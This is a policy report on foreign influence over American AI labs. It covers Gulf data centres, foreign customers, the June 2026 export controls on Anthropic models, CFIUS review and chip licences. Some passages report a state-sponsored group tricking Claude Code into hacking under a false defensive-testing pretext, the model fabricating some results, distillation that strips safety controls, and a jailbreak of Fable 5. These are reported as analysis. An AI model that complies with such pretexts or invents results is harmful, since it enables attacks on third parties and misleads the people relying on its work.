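The war that began in February 2026 brought the danger of military attack, which Aschenbrenner's example had left out. In early March drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. Hancock describes these as the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a big American technology company's data centres. Amazon moved work to other regions and warned of a long recovery. Its services in the region were still not back to normal in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

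In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of where it was supposedly being built. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had already attacked it during the war.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly changing its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. It was meant to fill a single 10-square-mile site but is now likely to become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering building halls underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in facilities inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors against drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power. The first phase is due to go ahead at its current site with some extra protection.

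These reports come from unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was to final. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The companies kept building through the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

None of this is evidence for the original fear that the host would steal from the labs, seize their machines or blackmail them. The UAE was a victim of the attacks. When the Commerce Department eased its export rules in July, it credited the country with a key role in advancing American interests during the war. If anything, the war brought the American and Emirati governments closer together. That is only modest reassurance about the host, since the two governments had the same enemy at the time.

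The attacks support Aschenbrenner's advice to build at home, but for a different reason. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian drones no matter how loyal the Emirati government is. Taking over OpenAI wouldn't change that, and a site owned by the US government might be a more tempting target than one a private company uses.

The redesign also involves a trade-off between the two dangers. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts evenly among ten sites, an attack that destroyed one would eliminate a tenth of the capacity. But there would be ten buildings to guard against theft, with more staff and more network links between them. Halls inside mountains would be safer from missiles, but American inspectors might find it harder to get in, especially if the Emirati armed forces used the same complex. Spreading the chips out would suit running models better than training them, because training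 works best when the chips are close together.

Air defence also gives the host influence. A lab with machines in Abu Dhabi depends on the Emirati government to defend them against Iranian attacks, and some of the equipment for this will probably be American. The July rules made it easier to export both AI chips and military equipment to the UAE. As American companies put more compute there, the UAE will have a stronger case for asking Washington to help defend it.

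## Foreign customers and limits on who may use American models

A foreign government that only buys access to a model is in a weaker position than one that owns shares in the lab or hosts its machines. It gets no votes in the company and normally no copy of the weights. The lab can also close a customer's account, but it can't remove a shareholder that way.

### What a customer can still gain

Foreign users can do serious harm with an American model without obtaining its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers got the model to comply by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses and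 collecting passwords. A few of the break-ins succeeded, but the model also made up some results, so the hackers had to check its work.

A customer can also train a rival model on the answers it buys, a technique called distillation. It sends the lab's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, though the result isn't an exact copy. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that outsiders have tried this and that a copied model might lack the original's safety controls. The lab can't take back answers it has already sent, so it has to spot distillation early.

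A large customer might also gain bargaining power over a lab that needs its money. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the company's listing documents, as reported in Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish a comparable figure.

Foreign customers have supplied a third of Anthropic's revenue, which is a large share, but no single government is likely to provide much of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the foreign share was still a third, that was about $11 billion. One government would have had to spend $3.3 billion in those nine months to provide a tenth of the company's revenue. American distributors matter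 far more to Anthropic, since partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 per cent of its 2025 sales.

### OpenAI's sales to governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for national governments, in May 2025. The company offered to help them build data centres at home and to provide customised versions of ChatGPT for their citizens. It also wanted partner countries to invest in the wider Stargate project. Stargate UAE was the first deal under the programme, so OpenAI was dealing with partner countries as customers, hosts and investors from the start.

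*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four of the Abu Dhabi agreements of 2 November 2026. In the first, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules. The pilot already covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. In the second, the sovereign fund Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks. The third is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The fourth concerns energy.

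Checking food permits is low-risk government work, but the pilot runs on chips inside the UAE, through a local service that OpenAI provides. A local service needs a copy of the weights nearby, so this customer's government is also the host. Epoch AI listed nothing as running at Stargate UAE three weeks later, so the copy is presumably in another data centre. An American official worried about theft would need to know which model OpenAI put there and who guards the building.

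These agreements probably make Abu Dhabi more dependent on OpenAI than OpenAI is on Abu Dhabi. A government that rebuilds its permit system around one company's models would have trouble switching. But Abu Dhabi also has leverage. Mubadala co-founded the OpenAI shareholder MGX, G42 is building Stargate UAE, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a new investment in OpenAI, as Lee noted. Inception42 will also help OpenAI reach other Emirati customers, so if the two fell out, OpenAI could lose sales well beyond Inception42's own spending. An American regulator looking only at the value of the government contract would underestimate this leverage.

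### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred those subsidiaries too, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The company argued that the law in places like China can force a firm to share data or help the intelligence services wherever it operates.

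Anthropic's new rule bars any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from a region Anthropic doesn't serve, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Singapore firm with a 60 per cent Chinese owner loses access, while one with a 40 per cent Chinese owner keeps it, even if that owner has enough votes to run the firm. The rule is harder to apply to chains of ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of a start-up, the Chinese share of the start-up is only 36 per cent, but the Chinese company controls it through a majority at each step. Anthropic says the rule is about control, so it should presumably bar the start-up.

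Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the block as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China in this way. No law required it, and Anthropic expected to lose revenue, which is evidence against the view that private labs will sell to anyone. Less than two months earlier, Amodei had told staff that the company would seek Gulf money, so Anthropic was loosening one limit on foreign ties while tightening another.

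The ban doesn't cover the Gulf, because Anthropic does business there. Anthropic's argument about legal pressure would apply to an Emirati state company too, since the UAE's rulers can also order a company to cooperate with their intelligence services. Anthropic evidently considers China a more dangerous customer than the UAE, which is reasonable, but this is a foreign policy judgement that a private company is making for itself.

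Enforcement is the weaker part. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that third parties have evaded its controls and that it has reported its own failures to comply with export rules. In an amended filing in November, it disclosed that customers it had caught breaking its usage policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic didn't say how many of these customers were foreign, and a company can break commercial terms without threatening security. Still, a lab that earns this much from rule-breakers has a financial reason to be slow to remove them.

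### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days starting on 12 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos has fewer and was meant only for a small group of security partners.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
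| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person may have either model; Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only; Anthropic then restores Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
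| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

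Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one piece of attack code Fable had produced.

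Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but outsiders can repeat a test on publicly available models. If the result holds, the order kept very little from a foreign hacker. Officials may have had another motive. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that they feared a China-linked group had got access to Mythos and might distil it, but the report relied on a single source and is weak evidence.

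Commerce treated the use of a model over a network as an export in itself, which was a new legal basis. Export law had previously dealt with AI mainly through chips, and briefly through model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce did this because a control on weights alone would not have covered ordinary customers, who never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

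*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two grounds in the government's letter. The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second ground justified cutting off Canadians. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

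Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, a dedicated team and some of its computing capacity for testing, although the government owned no part of the company.

### Reckless sellers or a capable regulator?

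The June dispute was about the safeguards on a product that Americans and foreigners could buy on the same terms. It did not involve a contract with a foreign government, so it is poor evidence that private labs sell recklessly to foreign states. If Sacks's account is accurate, the episode shows that a lab may keep selling a model after officials have asked it to stop. Anthropic's income from rule-breaking customers raises a similar concern. But the company had also voluntarily given up Chinese business and kept Mythos from the general public.

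One letter from the government stopped foreign sales within hours, which is strong evidence that it can stop them without owning the seller. This counts heavily against the claim that only state control can restrict a lab, at least in its choice of customers.

An advocate of state control could reply that the power was far too crude, because it cut off Americans when the government wanted to exclude only foreigners. Rasser (2026) makes a related criticism in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, arguing that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. But if the government had owned Anthropic, it would have had the same users and known just as little about their nationality. The practical fix is to make labs verify who their customers are before a crisis, at least for the most capable models, and a regulator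 can require that of a private company. Some users would lie or borrow an account, but they would do so under a state-owned lab too.

The legal weakness is more serious, because the government would lose its quickest tool if a court decided that using a model remotely is not an export. Congress could restore that tool by law, a much smaller step than buying or seizing the labs. Rozenshtein thinks Congress needs to act anyway, to set standards for when the government may switch a model off. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models, provided the process is fair and transparent.

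Clear standards would also limit abuse. The government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. This may have been a coincidence, but a power that officials can use against one disliked company is a worrying precedent for controlling the whole industry.

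Regulating customers could also come close to controlling labs. Mayer Brown reports that in June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. If officials routinely decided who could buy each new model, that would already amount to a large degree of state control, regardless of who owned the shares.

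### The fear of being cut off

Foreign customers learned in June that they could lose access to a model overnight for reasons unrelated to them. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) described a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin losing access at once. American users also lost access, but American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Security teams in allied countries waited while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

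The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disputes that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thinks it may have reflected a real security concern. The order made no distinction between allies and enemies, which supports Christakis on the motive. Whatever the motive, a European hospital or ministry would still be without the model.

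Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive and most countries lack the computing capacity.

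An open-weight model is the easier alternative, since a government can download and keep it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries afraid of losing American models will probably turn to Chinese ones. In July 2026, switching still meant accepting a weaker model for some work. British and American government testers had the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. That difference would matter to a government looking for flaws in its own defences, but might not matter for checking permits.

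Running an American model locally, as Abu Dhabi does, gives limited protection from US restrictions. The June letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports, so a model on Emirati chips would have needed a licence too. The customer would still keep the hardware and could load a different model onto it.

These fears complicate one argument against state control, which is that foreign buyers would trust a government-run lab less than a private one. They might, but they learned in June that private ownership did not protect them from Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier lab negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee from the lab alone would be worth little, because the lab has to obey an export order regardless of its contract. The US government would have to make the promise, and it could do that without owning the lab.

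## How CFIUS reviews foreign investment in AI labs

CFIUS can stop a foreign fund from buying shares in an American AI lab, or set conditions on the purchase, but only if the deal gives the fund control of the lab or one of a few specific rights. If the fund gets only a small stake with ordinary votes and a share of the profits, the deal is normally outside CFIUS's powers.

CFIUS dates from 1975, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). The Treasury leads it, and its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Justice. Its reviews used to cover deals that gave a foreign buyer control of an American business, but Congress widened its powers in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. The Treasury's detailed rules, in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in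 the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), took effect in February 2020.

### Which deals CFIUS can review

The rules define control as the power to decide important matters for a business through votes, board seats, a contract or some other arrangement. The buyer doesn't need a majority stake and doesn't have to use the power. A right to veto a lab's choice of customers could count as control. Ordinary protections for small shareholders, such as a right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage stake, do not count by themselves.

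The 2018 act added four kinds of transaction, which a Treasury summary on govinfo, the government's document site, sets out. One is the purchase or lease of certain land. Another is a smaller investment, without control, in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. "Critical technology" mostly means products and know-how that are already under export controls. CFIUS can review such an investment if it gives the foreign investor any one of three things, listed in FindLaw's *Covered investment*:

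- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate a director
- a say, other than by voting shares, in certain decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive data

CFIUS can review an investment of any size if it comes with certain rights. It can review a fund that holds 0.1 per cent of a lab's shares and has a board observer seat, but normally not one that holds 5 per cent without an observer seat or similar rights.

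A frontier lab probably qualifies as a sensitive business because of its data. The rules cover companies that hold certain health, financial and other personal details on more than a million people, and a popular chatbot collects many such details. A lab may also qualify as a maker of critical technology, but this is less certain because it depends on which export controls apply to its models at the time.

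The right to technical information does not include financial reports on a company's performance. MGX could therefore receive these reports from all three labs it has invested in without bringing its stakes under review.

A foreign state can also invest through a fund that someone else controls. The federal regulations (eCFR) give the example of a foreign investor who sits on a fund's advisory board but cannot control the fund. CFIUS cannot review the investor's indirect stake in a company the fund buys into if the investor gets no technical information, board rights or say in that company.

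The other two additions in the 2018 act make these limits harder to exploit. CFIUS can review a change in an existing investor's rights, such as when a passive shareholder obtains an observer seat. It can also review arrangements designed to evade the rules.

### When the parties have to file

Filing is usually voluntary. The National explains that companies file anyway because approval gives them a "safe harbour" against a later review. If they do not file, CFIUS can open a review itself, even after the deal has closed.

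*Mandatory declarations*, in the eCFR, requires a filing for two kinds of deal. In the first, a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of the votes in the buyer, and the buyer acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business. No Gulf fund is known to hold close to 25 per cent of a lab.

The second filing requirement applies to private and state-backed buyers alike. It covers deals that give the buyer control of a business, or one of the three rights, if the business has a critical technology that it would need US permission to export to that buyer. Most exceptions that let a company export without a licence do not remove the filing requirement, so investors from a country may still have to file even after the US government makes it easier to export technology there.

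The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. If they don't, the penalty can be as large as the value of the deal. A few close allies, such as Britain and Australia, get more lenient treatment, but the Gulf states do not.

### The same 2 per cent, with and without a board observer

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government buys 2 per cent of the voting rights in a lab that holds sensitive data on millions of Americans.

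| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent, no special rights | No | No |
| 2 per cent and an observer seat; the lab has no critical technology | Yes | No |
| 2 per cent and an observer seat; the lab has critical technology that needs a licence for the fund's country | Yes | Yes |
| 25 per cent and a board seat | Yes | Yes |

State ownership does not change the first three rows. It affects how worried officials are likely to be when they review a deal, but a 2 per cent stake is too small to trigger the special filing rule for state-backed buyers.

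The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models show how quickly a deal can move from the second row to the third. The Commerce Department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies, so the models probably counted as critical technology while the controls lasted. In that case, a Gulf fund that agreed on 15 June to buy shares with an observer seat would have had to file. If it had signed on 1 July, the day after Commerce withdrew the controls, it probably would not have had to. The filing requirement normally depends on the date of the binding agreement, even if the deal closes months later.

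It makes little sense for a state fund's duty to report a board observer to depend on whether a particular model is under export control at the time, because the observer would hear the same discussions either way.

### Deadlines, conditions and presidential orders

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which can lead to an investigation of up to another 45. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the President then has 15 days to decide. These periods total at most 120 days, but the parties can withdraw and refile, which restarts the process.

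CFIUS can clear a deal, suspend it while the review continues, or approve it with conditions. The conditions are usually set out in a mitigation agreement, a set of binding terms that the investor or the company accepts so that the deal can go ahead. Schwartz (2025) notes in *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* that the statute also lets CFIUS impose and enforce terms. An agreement for a Gulf fund's stake in a lab could bar the fund from seeing technical information, require the lab to report any request the fund made about models or security, and provide for a paid outside monitor.

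CFIUS conditions can give the state partial control of a single company. As part of the terms for a Japanese takeover of US Steel, the government received a golden share in the company, which gives it a right to consent to specified decisions. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) suggests that golden shares may become relevant to other prominent deals. But CFIUS can only impose conditions on a deal it can review, and a passive 1 per cent stake in OpenAI would not qualify.

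If conditions are not enough, CFIUS can recommend that the President block a deal or unwind one that has already closed. The President needs credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security, and must judge that other laws are inadequate. Courts cannot review those findings, but they can review the procedure. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a naval site. The court held that Ralls should have had a chance to see the unclassified evidence and answer it.

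The government may have to sue to enforce an order to sell. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to make two Chinese companies give up their interests in the American firm Jupiter Systems, as the President had ordered. The department called the lawsuit the first of its kind. Selling a minority stake in a lab would be simpler than separating a whole business, since the lab or another investor could buy the shares.

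### G42's stake in Cerebras

The best-documented CFIUS review of Gulf money in American AI concerned Cerebras, a California chip maker that competes with Nvidia. In 2024, Cerebras agreed to sell $335 million of shares to the Abu Dhabi company G42, already its largest customer. The purchase would have left G42 with more than 5 per cent of the company, according to Reuters reporting in CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025).

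Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of their deal. They then changed it so that G42 would buy nonvoting shares, and asked in September 2024 to withdraw the notice. They argued that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over nonvoting shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*.

The argument is only partly convincing. None of the three rights that bring a small stake under review depends on votes, so nonvoting shares with an observer seat would still be reviewable. Nonvoting shares may also become voting shares later. Cerebras described a class in its 2026 prospectus that converts one for one.

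In March 2025 CFIUS was still considering the companies' request to withdraw, and the uncertainty delayed Cerebras's plan to list on the stock market. Lawyers told Reuters that G42's past links with Huawei made approval politically risky. On 31 March Cerebras announced that it had clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had resolved "all open issues". Cerebras did not publish any conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials obtained security commitments or just accepted the nonvoting shares.

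Cerebras withdrew its listing documents later in 2025 and filed new ones in April 2026. In May it priced its shares at $185 each, which valued the company at $56 billion, according to The Information.

This is good evidence that CFIUS can get in the way of a minority Gulf investment. It held up G42's purchase for at least six months without ever formally blocking it. But the review did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi. *Risk Factors*, a chapter of the company's April 2026 filing, gives the figures:

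| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| Share from G42 | 85% | 24% |
| Share from MBZUAI | Not reported | 62% |
| Revenue from the two (calculated) | At least $247 million | $439 million |

MBZUAI is an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and accounting rules treat it and G42 as related parties. Cerebras's main customer changed, but the two still provided 86 per cent of its revenue in the year CFIUS gave its clearance. If either had asked Cerebras for a favour, its purchases would have given it far more influence than G42's shareholding. CFIUS could regulate G42's stake but had no general power over Cerebras's sales.

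### Have officials reviewed the Gulf's stakes in the labs?

There is no public report of a CFIUS review of MGX's shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, or of the Qatari and Saudi stakes. This is weak evidence that no review took place, because CFIUS keeps filings confidential. The Cerebras review became public largely because the company had to describe it to potential shareholders. Officials may have examined some of the labs' deals in private, or they may have had no power to do so if the funds received no special rights.

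Schwartz expects Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, PIF, to face a high risk of review because a government controls it, and thinks officials could also object to its links with Chinese AI. This is plausible for deals within CFIUS's jurisdiction, but state ownership alone does not give CFIUS jurisdiction over a small passive stake.

### A faster track for trusted investors

The Trump administration has been trying to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for a "fast-track" process based on objective standards, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). The policy covers investment in advanced technology by allies and partners. It expressly includes sovereign funds, provided they do not partner with America's adversaries, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

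The Treasury announced a pilot in May 2025 and asked for comments on a Known Investor Program in February 2026. An investor that files often would give CFIUS detailed information about itself in advance, so that officials could concentrate on the terms of each new deal. The proposed criteria include a history with CFIUS, a clean compliance record, and limited ties to adversary countries through owners, managers, staff or suppliers (Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026)). The criteria do not limit the program to named countries (Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026)), so a Gulf fund could qualify.

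The programme was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told The National that it should start early in 2027. He said it would not formally change the timetable but should make reviews more efficient. The Treasury has not named the investors in the pilot, so it is not known whether they include MGX or another Gulf fund.

For a Gulf fund, the main attraction may be trusted-investor status, since the legal deadlines stay the same. That gives Washington some leverage. Abu Dhabi reportedly moved G42's Chinese holdings to another fund, and a Saudi fund invested in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. If the Treasury counts holdings across all of a government's funds, it could demand real changes before admitting one of them. If it looks only at the fund that applies, a government could keep its Chinese investments in one fund and its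 American ones in another.

A weakness of the programme is that even thorough vetting of a fund does little to establish how much a lab has come to depend on it. An investor could pass every check on its Chinese links and still become the largest source of money for a lab that has trouble raising it elsewhere.

### The stricter rules for defence contractors

Defence contractors that handle classified information face a more demanding system than CFIUS review, which mostly has to wait for a transaction. Both the company and its staff need security clearances. Officials check for foreign ownership, control or influence before granting the company's clearance, and they keep checking for as long as the company holds it.

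The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The company formally excludes the investor from classified information |
| Minority stake with a board seat | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its seat, and cleared American directors oversee security |
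| Control, with a continuing role on the board | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a limited role, with extra restrictions on the most sensitive secrets |
| Control, but no role in running the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans vote the owner's shares and run the business |

A proxy board is the strictest of these arrangements, short of refusing clearance. The foreign owner chooses American citizens, subject to government approval, to exercise its voting rights. The owner still receives the profits and usually keeps a say over a few major events, such as the sale of the company. The Treasury has enough confidence in these arrangements to waive the filing duty based on critical technology for investments that a foreign owner makes solely through a cleared company operating under one of them.

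Proxy boards were designed for companies under foreign control, so they are a poor fit for AI labs, where the Gulf funds hold small stakes and someone else has the deciding votes. If MGX has no board rights at a lab, that lab would probably need only the board resolution in the first row.

The disclosure rules would be more useful. Cleared contractors must report foreign debts and contracts as well as foreign shareholders. On the government's standard form, they must state whether they get at least 5 per cent of their revenue from any one foreign source, or at least 30 per cent from foreign sources together. Cerebras would easily exceed both thresholds. Anthropic would have exceeded the second in 2025, when about a third of its revenue came from abroad. A similar form for labs could also cover negotiations over data centres and future investment.

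These rules apply only to contractors that want classified work, and they protect the classified part of a contractor's business. A lab could avoid them by leaving that work to a partner. To cover everything a lab does, Congress would have to tie the duty to something the lab can't avoid, such as training a model above a certain size.

Even then, the labs would remain private. The government approves the members of a proxy board but does not tell them which products to release or which customers to serve. This arrangement would not satisfy people who want state control because they think corporate leaders have too much power, but it better addresses concerns about foreign influence.

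### What falls outside CFIUS's powers

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses, so it has no general power over several of the ties that matter most:

- **Data centres abroad.** OpenAI's use of Stargate UAE does not give a foreign buyer any part of OpenAI. The Treasury has separate rules for American investment abroad, but they concern China, Russia, North Korea and other "countries of concern", according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).
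- **Sales.** A Gulf ministry can become a lab's customer without buying a share.
- **Dependence without rights.** A lab may try to please a fund because it hopes for money next year. Unless the fund gets control or a triggering right, there is nothing for CFIUS to review.
- **New ventures in the United States.** CFIUS generally cannot review a foreign investor that builds something new instead of buying into an existing business, except where the land is sensitive. This could leave out some Gulf money for new American data centres.

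Export licences can cover much of the first item, and the June order showed that they can also cover the second, unless a court rules otherwise. The third is the most serious gap, because a small shareholder's influence probably comes mainly from the lab's hope of further investment.

CFIUS cannot on its own bar a fund from every future investment round if the fund wants only passive shares. The President would need emergency powers or a new law to do that.

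Congress could close the gap by letting CFIUS review any purchase of a frontier lab's shares by a foreign state fund, whatever rights the shares carry. For listed shares, it could set a low threshold so that a fund would not have to file every time it bought through a broker. This would be a small change to an existing system, and much less drastic than taking over the labs.

### Secrecy and political pressure

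Elly Rostoum, of the think tank CEPA, argues that Washington is welcoming huge sums from foreign governments while warning about foreign threats to its technology. Rostoum adds that private equity firms do not have to name their investors, so a foreign government's money can be hard to trace. Rostoum also sees a risk that investors will influence companies the American military increasingly relies on.

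The administration has a reason to be lenient. By its own count, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia have promised $3.6 trillion in investments and other economic commitments. That is more than fifteen times the new foreign direct investment the United States recorded in 2025, so much of what they promised may never arrive. Still, the Treasury has to judge the risks of Gulf investment while the President is publicly seeking it.

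Politics can also make CFIUS slower and more cautious. In early 2025 the new administration had not yet filled the post that oversees reviews. Lawyers told Reuters that staff might be even less willing to risk a controversial approval after Elon Musk's team cut thousands of federal jobs. Cerebras's chief executive thanked the President when CFIUS finally cleared the deal. CFIUS published no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether politics decided the case.

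Defenders of secrecy reasonably argue that companies would be less open about their technology if competitors could read the filings, and that intelligence agencies could not explain what they knew about a fund in a public review. Several departments take part in each decision, Congress receives reports and can ask for briefings, and the Ralls ruling gives companies a right to see unclassified evidence against them. Rostoum also accepts that export law may stop a company from sharing controlled technology with an investor even after CFIUS has approved the investment.

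These safeguards protect the companies and inform Congress, but they do little to help anyone else judge whether the Gulf's stakes are safe. CFIUS could keep the evidence secret and still publish the main conditions it sets when a state fund invests in a frontier lab. The main terms of the US Steel golden share are already public.

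## How export licences govern AI chips sent to the Gulf

The Commerce Department uses export licences to control the advanced AI chips that go into Gulf data centres. In July 2026 it gave up much of its control over chips sent to the UAE, but Saudi buyers still need licences.

### Who needs a licence and who grants it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the strictest controls have started at a TPP of 4,800. The threshold is lower for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area,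 so that makers can't avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

The exporter normally applies for the licence. The exporter may be the chip maker, a server builder, or an American cloud company equipping its own site abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, the dispute goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can reach the president.

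A licence covers a set quantity of chips for a named recipient and use. Officials can specify the building where the chips are kept, require an American company to run it, exclude certain users and demand regular reports. The owner may need another licence to resell the chips abroad or to another company in the same country.

Export licences can carry detailed conditions. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider licences for some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip, case by case. Exporters had to certify that US supply was sufficient, have an outside party test the chips in the United States, and check customers and remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

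### The caps that never took effect

The licence requirement began to apply to the Gulf in late 2023. Saudi and Emirati buyers could in principle still get licences, but the Biden administration's rules effectively kept Nvidia's best chips out of both countries, according to *Trump’s AI thaw*, an analysis from the European think tank ECFR. Officials feared that chips would reach China through Gulf companies with Chinese partners. Microsoft was an exception and received approval for its Emirati site in 2024. The restrictions delayed large Gulf projects, and Chinese suppliers offered AI systems with few limits on their use.

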